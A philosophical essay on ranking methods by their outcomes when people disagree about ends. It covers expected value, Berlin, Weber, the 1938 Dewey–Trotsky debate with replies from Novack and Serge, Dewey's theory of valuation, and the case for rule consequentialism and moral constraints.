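# Judging methods by their outcomes when people disagree about the end

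## Methods, ends and outcomes: what the question is

Consequentialism is the view in moral philosophy that acts, rules and methods are better or worse only because their outcomes are better or worse. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who believed that only happiness is good in itself. But a consequentialist may hold any theory of what is good, as David Cummiskey explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), and some count creativity, fellowship or even ecosystems as good.

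That openness causes a difficulty, because people who judge a method by what it brings about seem to need some agreement on what is worth bringing about, and often they have none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes an official who sets speed limits. She might aim for fewer deaths. But everyone who dies on the road would have died some day anyway, so perhaps she should count years of life instead. Then a long miserable life would count as much as a long happy one, so perhaps she should count happiness, which means also counting the hours drivers lose on slow roads. Each step changes her aim, and possibly the limit she ought to set.

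### The terms

A method, or means, is a repeatable way of acting that someone chooses in order to bring something about. A 30-mph limit on every residential street is a method, while stopping one driver is an act. A single act can seem better than the alternative even when it would be worse as a general practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a short river where most people who live along it throw their garbage into the water. One more bag makes no difference to the river, and throwing it in saves its owner a drive to the dump, so throwing it in seems better. But if everyone drove to the dump, the river would soon be clean, and each of them would gain far more from that than they lost by driving. Philosophers disagree about which of these judgments should guide a single resident, but someone choosing a method for all the residents only needs to judge the practice.

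Repetition also changes what counts as evidence. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* describes a choice between a medical procedure that always causes ten minutes of pain and a riskier one that has a 90% chance of causing none and a 10% chance of causing twenty minutes. The riskier procedure averages two minutes, so it is the better method. If one patient suffers the twenty minutes, the act has turned out worse than the alternative would have, but the method is no worse for it. Over a hundred patients, it should still spare about 800 minutes of pain.

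An end is what the user of a method means to bring about. An outcome is everything that happens because someone used the method, intended or not. The American philosopher John Dewey called the result an agent has in mind the end-in-view, to distinguish it from the actual result. If a donor gives $100 to a charity called Malaria Aid and later learns that the group spreads malaria, the donor's end was to reduce disease, but the outcome was an outbreak. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber said that political results regularly differ from the original aim and often stand in a paradoxical relation to it. Consequentialists usually count an action among its own consequences. If a method works by deceiving people, the deception is part of the outcome, and anyone who thinks deception is bad can judge the method worse for it.

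Some ends are themselves means to further ends. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1969) suggested that liberals value the right to take part in government chiefly because it protects an area of life in which nobody interferes with them. For these liberals, non-interference is a final end, wanted for its own sake, and the vote is a means to it. Other people want authority in their own hands and would want it even if it protected nothing. When the two groups argue over voting rights, both may think they disagree about an end, although the liberals would give way if they learned that voting does not protect their liberty. Berlin thought that democracies had at times suppressed this liberty.

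### The ranking as a formula

Decision theorists rank options by their expected value, and the same calculation ranks methods:

V(m) = Σ P(o | m) × v(o), summed over every possible outcome o

Here m is a method, P(o | m) is the probability of outcome o if someone uses m, and v(o) is how good that outcome would be. The value of a method is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The best method is the one with the highest total.

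The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates twice whether a walker should take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6, each time with a different set of values. Suppose one set belongs to Alice and the other to Bob.

| | Wet | Dry, carrying umbrella | Dry, hands free | Total for taking it | Total for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
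| Bob | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 to Alice, and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 to Bob. Alice should take the umbrella and Bob should not.

Neither of them consulted a fixed list of permitted or forbidden methods, drawn up before the case was considered. No term in the formula stands for such a list, so, as Cummiskey notes in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, a consequentialist rules out no action on principle alone. Philosophers who believe in constraints, prohibitions that hold even where breaking them would have the better outcome, object to this.

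The formula has other requirements. Someone has to supply the options, and the formula can't rank a method nobody has thought of, so the top-ranked method may still be a poor one. Someone has to estimate the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* recounts a dispute among consequentialists over whether an act is right because of its actual consequences or because of those the agent could foresee, but a person choosing a method beforehand can consider only the foreseeable ones. Every outcome also needs a value, and an order of preference is not enough to provide one. Alice and Bob put the three outcomes in the same order, but Alice places "dry, carrying umbrella" halfway between her worst outcome and her best, and Bob places it a third of the way up. At a 0.6 chance of rain, the umbrella is worth taking only for someone who places that outcome more than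 four tenths of the way up.

Judging methods by their outcomes doesn't require people to calculate before every act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most consequentialists treat good outcomes as the standard for a right choice but leave open how people should choose. For example, an investor may judge her choices by total return, and her best procedure may still be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Methods suit this approach well because a person can do the calculation once and then follow the method out of habit.

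### Where the dispute enters

Alice and Bob have the same options and believe the same forecast, and they differ only in v. A dispute over ends affects the ranking through v, because a person who rejects an end gives it no value and a person who cares less about it gives it less. The formula puts almost no limit on which ends v can include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas would count as consequentialist.

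Adding the two people's totals doesn't settle the disagreement, because the size of the unit in which each person's values are written is arbitrary. With the current numbers, taking the umbrella gets 5 + 4 = 9 and leaving it gets 4 + 4.4 = 8.4, so the sum favours taking it. Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by ten changes nothing about what Bob prefers, but taking it then gets 45 and leaving it gets 48. Decision theorists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. If the numbers represent only each person's own preferences, there is no fact about whether Bob's 10 is as much as Alice's 10. Adding them requires a further judgement about how much each person's concerns should weigh, and the parties may dispute that judgement too.

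### What experts can settle

In the formula, the options and the probabilities are matters of fact, but v is not. Berlin opened his 1958 Oxford lecture with a strong version of this idea. He claimed that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and that these are technical questions experts can settle, as engineers or doctors settle their arguments. On his view, political philosophy exists because people disagree about ends. He dismissed the objection that even a society of saintly anarchists would have constitutional problems to argue about, because he thought those problems would be technical too.

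Jeremy Waldron, who later held the same Oxford chair, found this one-sided. The University of Oxford's *Professor Jeremy Waldron delivers inaugural Chichele Lecture* summarises his case for turning political theory back towards institutions such as representation and two-chamber legislatures. His argument is a complaint about the neglect of institutions more than a refutation of Berlin, since a question about legislatures can be hard and important and still be technical in Berlin's sense. But it highlights that people with different ends also need institutions, and will not judge them by one shared standard.

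The umbrella case points to a more serious limit on Berlin's claim. Alice and Bob share the same ends, staying dry and keeping their hands free, yet no meteorologist can tell them what to do. For only technical questions to remain, people must agree on the whole of v, including how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Berlin himself thought such agreement could not be reached. Late in the same lecture he argues that human ends are many, that some cannot be realised together, and that supposing all values can be graded on one scale treats moral decision as something a slide rule could do.

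He also saw a danger in the opposite belief. People who are certain that a perfect final state is within reach will think any method of bringing it nearer is fully justified, and he thought this kind of certainty gave history's worst persecutors their confidence. A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose someone values the perfect society at a million and the suffering a method causes at minus a thousand. The method's expected benefit then outweighs the suffering if it raises the chance of the perfect society by more than one in a thousand.

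Weber distinguished fact from value some forty years before Berlin, and in more detail. In *Science as a Vocation*, he wrote that a scholar can tell people what means their position commits them to and what side effects they will have to accept along with the end. If they find the means intolerable, they must choose between the end and the means, and a teacher can make them face that choice but cannot make it for them. A scholar can also show which ultimate outlook a practical position is consistent with, but science cannot determine which outlook to choose. Medicine, for example, presupposes that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, but whether a given life is worth living is not a medical question. A technician can work within such a presupposition because his end is given, whereas no end is given when the question is an ultimate one.

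Weber adds that the conflict between ultimate values can never end, but he does not prove it. No experiment could decide between French and German culture, to use his example, but argument might still change someone's mind. His account also lets facts influence which ends people pursue, because someone who learns what they would have to sacrifice for an end may give it up.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber turned from what scholars can know to how people act. He contrasted an ethic of conviction (his English translators call it an "ethic of ultimate ends") with an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of his actions, and takes people's ordinary failings into account when predicting those results. Weber's example of the ethic of conviction is a convinced syndicalist, a believer in revolutionary trade-union action. Weber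 says this man will be entirely unmoved by proof that his action will strengthen reaction and deepen the oppression of his own class. He holds himself responsible only for keeping the flame of protest alive, and blames any bad results on the world or on other people's stupidity.

Weber thought that choosing means remained hard even for people who care about results. During the First World War one faction of revolutionary socialists preferred some more years of war followed by revolution to an immediate peace without one. Weber thought any trained socialist would have had to admit that the revolution could achieve only another bourgeois economy, without its feudal remnants. Someone who shares the socialists' end can reject their method on that forecast. But Weber denied that any ethics could settle when, and how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. Once v is fixed, a consequentialist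 can correctly reply that the formula always settles this in favour of whichever method has the higher total, but fixing v is a choice that Weber said no science could make. His responsible politician is also not quite a consequentialist. Weber admired the mature person who weighs consequences in earnest and at some point refuses to go further, and he concluded that the two ethics complete each other.

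### Two questions

The syndicalist and the umbrella-carriers raise different problems. Alice and Bob both decide by outcomes but differ over what the outcomes are worth, whereas the syndicalist does not decide by outcomes. A consequentialist could blur this difference by counting the protest itself as an outcome and giving it an enormous value, which would turn the syndicalist's disagreement with Weber into another dispute over v. Some philosophers hold that every plausible moral theory can be put in this form. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, calling a theory consequentialist would then mean very little.

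It is better to keep two questions separate. The first is whether we can rank methods by their outcomes without a fixed list. The formula shows that someone could compute such a ranking, but not that anyone should act on it. This question arises even among people who share an end. Two doctors may both want to save as many lives as they can, yet one may refuse to kill a healthy patient for his organs. The second question is whether we can rank methods by their outcomes when people disagree about the end. It arises even among people who keep no list. Two officials may be willing to consider any speed limit but disagree about how many hours of driving time a life is worth.

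People who disagree about v may still agree on the ranking. At a 0.6 chance of rain, Alice and Bob differ on whether to take the umbrella. If the chance were above two thirds, both would do better to take it, and if it were below a half, both would do better to leave it at home, even though they would still disagree about the values.

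## Judging every method by its consequences: Dewey against Trotsky

In 1938 Leon Trotsky and John Dewey argued in a New York magazine about how to choose a method. Both believed that only consequences can justify one. Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, was living in exile in Mexico. Stalin's prosecutors had accused him at the Moscow Trials of plotting against the Soviet state, and Dewey had headed the commission of inquiry that cleared him. Stalin's defenders abroad excused the trials as necessary to protect socialism. Some of Stalin's critics replied that Marxism led to such trials because Marxists think the end justifies the means, and that Trotsky would have done the same if he had stayed in power. Trotsky wrote *Their Morals and Ours* against these critics.

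### Trotsky's argument

In *The “amoralism” of Lenin*, a late chapter of the essay, Trotsky argued that even telling the truth is good or bad depending on what it serves. A worker who tells his employer what the strikers are planning betrays them, and armies treat a soldier as a spy if he tells the enemy the truth.

In the closing chapter, Trotsky stated his general principle that only an end can justify a means, but the end needs to be justified too. A Marxist, he wrote, counts an end as justified if it leads to greater human power over nature and to the abolition of the power of some people over others. He imagined a critic asking whether anything is permissible in pursuit of this end, and replied that whatever really leads to the liberation of mankind is permissible.

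By this test, Trotsky rejected methods that set one group of workers against another, try to make the masses happy without their participation, or teach them to worship leaders instead of trusting themselves. He thought workers could be free only if they freed themselves, so a party that lied to them or staged false trials was working against liberation. This reasoning let him condemn Stalin without adopting a general rule against lying, and he saw nothing wrong with German workers deceiving Hitler's police.

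Trotsky wrote that his criteria give no "ready answer" about what is permissible in each separate case, and that no automatic answers exist. In his view, moral problems in a revolution are also problems of strategy and tactics, and people have to solve them from the movement's experience, using theory to interpret it.

Trotsky's example was assassination. He sympathised with Irish, Russian, Polish and Indian terrorists who fought oppression, but he thought what mattered was whether their method could reach the goal. He believed that theory and experience both showed it could not, because a lone assassin cannot replace a mass movement. He viewed civil war differently, and would have called it completely expedient for a revolutionary to blow up General Franco and his staff during the war in Spain. He judged assassination by what it would achieve in the circumstances, and neither permitted nor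 forbade it in general.

Between the principle and the examples, however, Trotsky claimed that liberation can come only through revolution, and that the morality of the working class therefore "deduces a rule for conduct from the laws of the development of society". He called class struggle the law of all laws. He then restated his test to permit only those means that unite the revolutionary workers, fill them with hostility to oppression and raise their courage. A method could do all of this without liberating anyone, so the new test gives the same results as the old one only if revolutionary struggle does lead to liberation.

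### Dewey's objection

In *Means and Ends* (1938), Dewey began by agreeing with Trotsky. Both rejected conscience, a moral sense and eternal truths as foundations for morality, and both held that only consequences could justify a means. Dewey accepted liberation as the end and said that non-Marxists might too. He also thought Trotsky's original test was sound, provided Trotsky kept to it.

Dewey's objection depends on his distinction between the end-in-view and the actual result. An end-in-view is an idea that guides what people do, as the idea of a finished house guides a builder, but it can't justify what they do. Dewey thought the maxim that the end justifies the means had earned its bad name because people use the end-in-view to justify the means. They are so sure of the good they intend that they see no need to find out what their methods produce. Their sincerity doesn't justify their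 methods, because a sincere belief that a method will work may still be false.

Suppose a new government jails its opponents without trial to protect a young republic. The ministers may sincerely want a free country, but on Dewey's account that wish gives them no justification unless they have good grounds for thinking that jailing people will leave the country freer than their other options would.

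Someone who wants to liberate mankind should therefore examine every method that might achieve this, without choosing one beforehand, and judge each by its probable consequences. Dewey complained that Trotsky hadn't done this. Trotsky deduced class struggle from a supposed law of history, so he never had to compare it with other methods. Dewey likened this to a physician who accepts some law of biology, deduces from it the only means to health, and sees no point in looking at more biological evidence.

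Dewey's complaint holds even if the law of class struggle is true, because it might drive all of history without driving it towards liberation. He added that if a law determines the means, it also determines their consequences, and nobody is entitled to assume that these will be the ones they hoped for.

Dewey allowed that class struggle could be a means to liberation if someone showed this from its actual results. But there are many ways to conduct a class struggle, and he asked how anyone could choose between them except by comparing their consequences. Near the end of his essay, he suggested that the course of the revolution in the Soviet Union might be easier to explain once people noticed that its means had come from a supposed law. He gave no historical evidence for this and called it only conceivable.

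Dewey is right about Trotsky's largest choice, the choice of revolution as the method. Trotsky's claim that only revolution can bring liberation takes up half a sentence in the closing chapter, and he doesn't compare revolution there with any other route. After rejecting every traditional list of permitted methods, he in effect permitted only one. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* observes that Dewey's main complaint was about this prior choice of class struggle, not about means and ends as such.

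Dewey was less fair to Trotsky about the smaller choices, those between forms of class struggle. He asked how anyone could make them without looking at consequences. Trotsky could have answered that he had judged assassination by its consequences and reached different verdicts for peace and for civil war. Dewey didn't discuss that example. He also named no alternative to class struggle, so he called for a comparison of methods but didn't begin one.

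### Novack's reply

Trotsky wanted to answer Dewey but other work prevented him, and in 1940 one of Stalin's agents murdered him. George Novack, an American Marxist who had helped to set up Dewey's commission, defended Trotsky in *Liberal Morality* (1965). Novack denied that Trotsky had simply deduced his means, arguing that the laws of class struggle are generalisations from a long historical record. He said that Thucydides, Plato and Aristotle had described conflict between classes and that Marxists later explained it. In his view, people can apply a generalisation this well tested to new cases, as they do other scientific laws.

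Novack also thought Dewey's demand for an open mind was impossible to meet, because nobody starts afresh each time. A lathe operator already knows that a soft bit won't cut hard steel. Similarly, workers who want higher pay know roughly how their employer will respond, since employers have resisted wage claims for generations. That's why they form unions and go on strike instead of asking one at a time. People see the results of a choice only after making it, so they have to base it on what earlier choices led to.

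This is a good account of how people choose methods, but Dewey probably did not deny it. He wrote that history was certainly relevant to whether class struggle works, but he rejected treating the question as closed. Novack replied that if every negotiation were an experiment, nobody could regard one method as better than another beforehand. His conclusion doesn't follow. A doctor may expect a drug to cure 80% of her patients, prescribe it for that reason, and still watch how each patient responds. In an expected value calculation, the probability of a good outcome can be high but below 1, and new evidence can change it.

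Novack's evidence has a more serious gap. Machinists have watched hard bits cut steel many times, and unions have seen strikes raise wages. Thucydides and the others saw classes fight, but neither they nor Novack had seen a class struggle abolish the power of some people over others. Novack's evidence shows that classes come into conflict and that organised workers can win concessions, but Trotsky claimed that class struggle leads to liberation and that nothing else does. The most important trial of that claim was the Soviet Union, where Novack himself thought the result was a regime of terror.

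Novack also argued from Dewey's social position. He said that middle-class liberals claim to be impartial between methods but nearly always prefer the one that meets least resistance. This may be true of many liberals. Such a bias would be a reason to check Dewey's comparisons carefully, but he made none, and the bias is not evidence about whether class struggle works better than the alternatives.

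### Serge and the secret police

Victor Serge, who had worked for the Bolsheviks after the revolution and later joined the opposition to Stalin, translated *Their Morals and Ours* into French. His 1940 criticism of it, *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours*, first appeared in 2015. Serge agreed with Trotsky about the hypocrisy of conventional morality and the harshness that civil war requires. He also saw no point in debating whether ends justify means, because anyone who wants an end must want the means that suit it, just as someone who wants to write picks up a pen and not a revolver.

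But Serge then applied this to the Cheka, the Bolsheviks' secret police, which judged people in secret from case files. It never saw the accused, gave them no right to a defence, and answered only to the government. Serge asked whether anyone could found a republic of free workers with an institution like that. He wrote that building a huge prison takes different tools from building a workers' democracy.

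Serge's evidence was that Stalin had come to power without needing a violent counter-revolution. Between 1923 and 1936, Stalin and the party bureaucracy defeated their opponents and then began to massacre them, using government machinery that others had built. So Serge thought socialists had to ask whether the Bolshevik system had been flawed from early on. He complained that Trotsky refused to ask this and treated everything the party had done before 1923 as beyond reproach. Yet party members had argued in 1918 about how the Cheka should work and whether it should exist.

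Serge had made this complaint about the Cheka before, and Trotsky (1939) had answered it in *Moralists and Sycophants Against Marxism*. He argued that public trials are possible only under a stable government, and that in a civil war they would reveal details of conspiracies, which are as sensitive as an army's plans. He conceded that secret trials greatly increase the chance of mistakes, but asked what more anyone could conclude from that.

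Trotsky defended taking hostages in a similar way. Serge had joined a Spanish party whose militia killed people at the front, and if asked how this differed from Franco's killing, Serge would have to say that his side was fighting to free people. Trotsky claimed the same defence for taking hostages. He added that hostages at least have ties to one of the two sides, whereas a shell kills whoever is near. He then invited Serge to draft a moral code for civil war, which would start by banning hostages and secret trials, then ban artillery, and finally bayonets.

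The joke does show that Serge couldn't object to shooting hostages merely because it is killing, but it doesn't show that banning hostage-taking must lead to banning bayonets. An army that gave up all its weapons would certainly lose, while one that gave up taking hostages might still win. Trotsky's own test requires people to work out which methods they can give up and still win.

Trotsky's answer about secret trials is also incomplete. He considered whether they help to win a civil war, while Serge wanted to know what a secret court does after the war. Trotsky could not dismiss Serge's question, because on his own principle victory is only a means to liberation. If a method wins the war and then helps a dictator, both results count when we judge it.

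Serge's case is also limited, because he had only one revolution to study, and it took place amid war, poverty and foreign hostility. He couldn't show that the Bolsheviks would have survived without the Cheka, or that Stalin would have failed to build a secret police if he hadn't inherited one. He rightly presented the history as something socialists needed to investigate. He also came closer than Dewey to doing what Dewey recommended, since he examined the consequences of one method. Even his demand that revolutionaries forbid themselves some effective methods rested on outcomes, because he thought those methods would not bring about socialism.

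### What the exchange took for granted

Dewey described a free and unprejudiced search for means "given the liberation of mankind as end". His procedure starts once people have agreed on the end. He and Trotsky could argue about means because both accepted the same phrase for it.

Dewey and Trotsky may not have meant the same thing by liberation. In his 1939 article, Trotsky wrote that a revolutionary party must use state power against dangers that include the "backward layers" of the working class. The anarchist Wayne Price disagrees. In *Our Morals and Theirs*, he takes liberation to mean a democratic, self-managed cooperative society, the opposite of dictatorship by an enlightened few. Suppose a ruling party takes over the factories, doubles their output and bans strikes. A follower of Trotsky and a follower of Price could agree on these facts, yet one might call the result progress towards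 liberation and the other a defeat. Dewey's advice to study consequences without preconceptions would not settle their disagreement, because they would already have followed it.

### Appraising an end by what it costs

A year later, in *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey (1939) went further and argued that studying the means should sometimes change people's minds about the end. He distinguished prizing something, which is liking it or holding it dear, from appraising it, which is judging it by what it takes to get and what it leads to.

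The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates the argument with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a fall would injure her seriously, so she decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. A hungry-looking bear on the far side would be another reason not to cross. She gives up her end because of what she learned while looking for a means to it. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what pursuing it would involve.

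Dewey's best-known example comes from *Upon Roast Pig*, the English essayist Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of cooked meat. A swineherd's son called Bo-bo accidentally burns down the family cottage with some pigs inside. He touches a pig, burns his fingers, licks them, and becomes the first person to taste crackling. His father is horrified until he tries it himself. The two keep their discovery secret, but in Food Canon's retelling, *You don't need to burn a whole house down* (2013), the neighbours grow suspicious because the family's house keeps catching fire.

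Dewey asked why this is funny. The family wanted roast pork and got it, so if an end had value regardless of the means, burning down a house for every dinner would not be absurd. He concluded that readers laugh because they consider the loss of the house and compare it with other ways to cook a pig.

The story supports two lessons. If the family can build an oven, they should keep their end and change their method, which requires only the comparison of means that Dewey had recommended in 1938. If burning a house were the only way to cook a pig, they would have to ask whether pork is worth a house, and they might decide to go without. Dewey's claim about ends depends on this second case. Even then, the pork would taste as good as before, but they would have learned that it isn't worth burning a house for. In the formula, v is the value of a whole outcome, such as having pork and no house,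 so someone who values the pork alone has left out part of what will happen.

Dewey went further and claimed that appraisal can change what people like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has always cared more about price and durability than style when buying a suit. Now he needs one for interviews that could lead to a much better-paid job. He may decide that style matters more this time, or that durability hardly matters because he'll wear the suit only once, and by the time he decides, he may care about style more than he used to. If Dewey is right, people work out some of their values while they compare the options.

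### Can appraisal settle a dispute over ends?

Suppose Alice and Bob, the pair who disagreed about the umbrella, come to the ditch together. Alice wants to go on to the lake and Bob wants to go home. Both see that one of them would probably fall off the log. If both want to avoid an injury more than Alice wants to reach the lake, they will agree to turn back. A fact about the means has then settled a dispute about the end, which Weber also allowed could happen. Many real disputes may be like this, since people often argue for an end before they know what they would have to risk or give up to reach it.

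Seeing the log settles the matter only because they feel much the same about falling. If Alice were a climber who didn't mind the risk, she would look at the log and go on. Appraisal can even start a dispute. If they had both set out for the lake, they might have disagreed once they saw the log.

Critics of Dewey have long objected that his theory explains only how to value things as means. They say that either some ultimate end needs no further justification, or desire supplies our ends and reasoning just serves them. Dewey replied that nobody fully understands an end before working out how to reach it, so there is no finished end for reasoning to serve. This is a good reply to someone who thinks ends are fixed, but it doesn't remove the need for a starting point. Dewey admitted that judgment at some point meets "the brute act of holding something dear". For example, the woman at the ditch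 gives up the lake because she doesn't want to be hurt, without appraising that wish at the time.

Dewey had described the same requirement in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916). A man may enjoy talking to friends, hearing a symphony, eating, reading and earning money, and he has no need to rank them until they conflict. Then he has to judge them by some further end. He may well have one that decides the matter for him, but two people who disagree about ends may also disagree about the further end, and then they have no shared standard to judge by.

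Dewey answered that people can later appraise what they now value, partly by acting on it and seeing how they like the result. He treated a value judgment as a kind of prediction, roughly that if you try this you will like it. This approach does seem to suit some disputes. Two colleagues who disagree about whether an office should be quiet or sociable could try a month of each, and they might end up agreeing. But one might love the quiet month and the other hate it. The experiment would then have confirmed one prediction for each of them, and they would still need a way to decide about the office.

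Trotsky and Serge had both lived through a far larger trial. Both had served the revolution, condemned Stalin, and knew that the Cheka's secret courts made mistakes. They disagreed partly about whether those courts had helped make Stalin's dictatorship possible, a factual question on which better history could have brought them closer together. But Trotsky could have accepted all of Serge's history and still believed that losing the civil war would have been worse.

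## Whether to rule some methods out in advance

Serge wanted revolutionaries to forbid themselves certain methods, which would limit the open search that Dewey recommended. Defenders of a fixed list of forbidden methods usually argue that people make mistakes, that certain acts are wrong in themselves, or that people need to know what others will do.

### Rules for people who make mistakes

The argument from error comes from consequentialists themselves. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley wrote in 1712 that people should frame rules for the good of mankind, but then follow those rules when they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes him as arguably the first rule-consequentialist, and explains why calculating before each act tends to go badly. People often don't know the consequences, and finding out can take more effort than the decision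 is worth. Even when they have the facts, they make mistakes, especially if they are in a hurry or stand to gain.

Mill thought people could rely on what earlier generations had learned about which acts turn out well. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he compared people who do this to sailors, who don't have to do their astronomy at sea because they carry an almanac with the calculations done.

The philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as keeping promises, mostly out of habit. At the critical level, they ask which principles are worth having and answer by looking at the consequences. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics uses promises to show how the levels are related. People keep a promise because they made it, but if they ask why anyone should keep promises, the consequentialist answer is that cooperation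 depends on trust. Hare's scheme leaves people to decide when to move from one level to the other, and a man who wants to break a promise will easily persuade himself that he should be thinking at the critical level.

Following a common rule can be sensible even for someone who estimates that breaking it would have better consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Paul, who is considering stealing from his grandmother to help the poor. As far as he can tell, the theft would have the best consequences, but he remembers that people generally think stealing is wrong. He can treat their opinion as evidence about consequences, even if none of them is a consequentialist. Just as a hiker who has handled gold a few times can recognise it without knowing what gold is, a community can learn from centuries of experience which acts cause trouble.

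The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust Paul's estimate in particular. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggested that people evolved to seek power while sincerely believing that they seek it for everyone's good. He compared such a person to a computer running on "corrupted hardware". If this bias affects someone's judgment, his belief that he should seize power is weak evidence that he should. Yudkowsky proposed a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He argued that a softer rule, against doing it when it merely *seems* beneficial, wouldn't stop anyone, because each usurper would reply that in his case the benefit was real.

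Yudkowsky regarded this as consequentialist reasoning applied one level up, to ways of deciding. He thought the right rule depends on the direction of the bias. People who overestimated the harm their actions did to others would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, and they would need a rule telling them to help themselves. His argument therefore needs evidence that people err in their own favour. He referred to historical statistics without giving any, although many usurpers in history did promise to serve the people.

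### How often a good judge goes wrong

A small calculation shows how strong the argument from error can be. Suppose officials sometimes propose jailing people without trial, and that this would do more good than harm in 5% of the cases where they propose it. A judge decides each case and classifies 90% of them correctly, whichever kind they are. A justified use gains 10 units of value and an unjustified use loses 100. In 1,000 cases, the results are:

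| | Cases | Cases the judge approves | Value of each use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | 50 | 45 | +10 | +450 |
| Unjustified | 950 | 95 | −100 | −9,500 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | about −65 on average | −9,050 |

The judge is right nine times out of ten, but when she says that jailing someone is justified, she is right in only 45 of 140 cases, or about 32%. Most of the cases that reach her are unjustified, so the 10% of those that she wrongly approves outnumber her correct approvals. Each jailing she approves loses about 65 units on average. A complete ban would give up the 450 units gained from correct approvals but avoid the 9,500 lost to mistaken ones.

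With a gain of 10, the ban would still do better if the harm from an unjustified use were far smaller, as long as it was more than about 4.7 units. With a loss of 100, the judge would have to classify about 99.5% of cases correctly to do better than the ban.

If she knew all these figures, she wouldn't need a ban on the method. She would see that she was right only a third of the time when she approved it, and would never act on her approval. But people rarely know their error rates, and those who do may think they are the exception. A ban protects against a judge who trusts her own confidence without allowing for how often she is wrong.

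With these figures, the argument for the ban fails if a justified use gains more than about 211 units instead of 10, because the judge would then do better than the ban despite all her mistakes. This is why people who propose a drastic method tend to describe an enormous benefit, such as a perfect society. They may also be wrong about the size of that benefit.

Another alternative to a ban is to require several judges to agree. With two judges, each as accurate as the first and making mistakes independently, the method would still lose 545 units over the thousand cases. With three, it would gain about 270, because all three would wrongly approve only about one case in the thousand. The argument from error therefore supports a ban most clearly where one person or faction decides alone, as the Cheka nearly did. Three real judges would do worse than calculated here if they read the same police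 file or feared the same minister, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the rule decides what is wrong

Hare sees rules as a way of getting good results, and he thinks an act's own consequences still determine whether it was right. Rule consequentialists disagree. In the philosopher Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. On this view, stealing is wrong even on the rare occasion when it would do more good than harm.

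The burden of teaching a code favours short and simple rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a simple code worth *n* units once people accept it with a more demanding code worth *n* + 5. Getting children to absorb the code subtracts 1 unit for the simple code and 7 for the demanding one. The simple code is therefore better, at *n* − 1 units against *n* − 2.

Critics used to argue that rule consequentialism collapses into judging each act separately. If stealing would do more good in some situation, "don't steal, except in that situation" seems a better rule than "don't steal". After enough amendments, the code would require whatever has the best outcome each time. Rule consequentialists reply that people have to learn and live by the code. A thief would find an exception that suited him, and his neighbours, knowing this, would stop trusting the rule to protect their property.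 This is a good reply, and it depends on the same weakness that Yudkowsky described, people's tendency to find exceptions that suit them.

Critics also ask why anyone who cares about outcomes should keep a rule when breaking it would clearly be better. Hooker's defenders answer that the theory consists of only two claims, that consequences select the rules and that the rules determine what is wrong. It doesn't require anyone to produce the most good, so it doesn't contradict itself. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this defence is less secure for people who came to the theory because they wanted to judge things by their consequences. Someone who ranks methods by outcomes is in that position, so she has good reason to keep a list of ruled-out methods as Hare would, as a tool, and to change it if the evidence about its results changes.

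Rule consequentialists don't want people to keep a rule if a city will burn as a result, so their code includes a duty to prevent disaster even by breaking other rules. The theory still doesn't judge each act separately, because a slightly better outcome isn't enough to justify breaking a rule. It is unclear how bad a disaster has to be to justify it, and the answer is probably different for telling a lie than for injuring an innocent person.

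### Constraints that do not rest on outcomes

All these lists depend on facts about people. If judges became more accurate or less selfish, some methods might come off the lists. Other philosophers think that some methods would stay forbidden even then. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who coined the term "consequentialism" in 1958, thought that people shouldn't even consider some acts. She didn't want to argue with anyone who considered it an open question whether to have a court execute an innocent man, because she thought such a person showed a corrupt mind.

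The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the idea with a surgeon who could save five patients only by killing a sixth and grinding up his body for medicine. Consequentialists often reply that the killing would have bad results, because keeping such a terrible secret would damage the surgeon's friendships and his work, and many later patients would suffer for it. This reply may well be correct, but it makes the killing wrong because of these later effects, whereas a believer in constraints thinks it is wrong because of what it does to the sixth patient.

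The American philosopher Thomas Nagel looked for an explanation in what the agent aims at. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he describes a driver whose friends are badly hurt in a crash on a deserted road. The driver finds a house with a car, but the frightened owner locks herself in the bathroom. He could make her give up the keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. He would have to aim at the child's pain, and twist harder if it didn't hurt enough. Nagel thought aiming at the pain gives the driver a reason against the act that he wouldn't have if the pain were a side effect.

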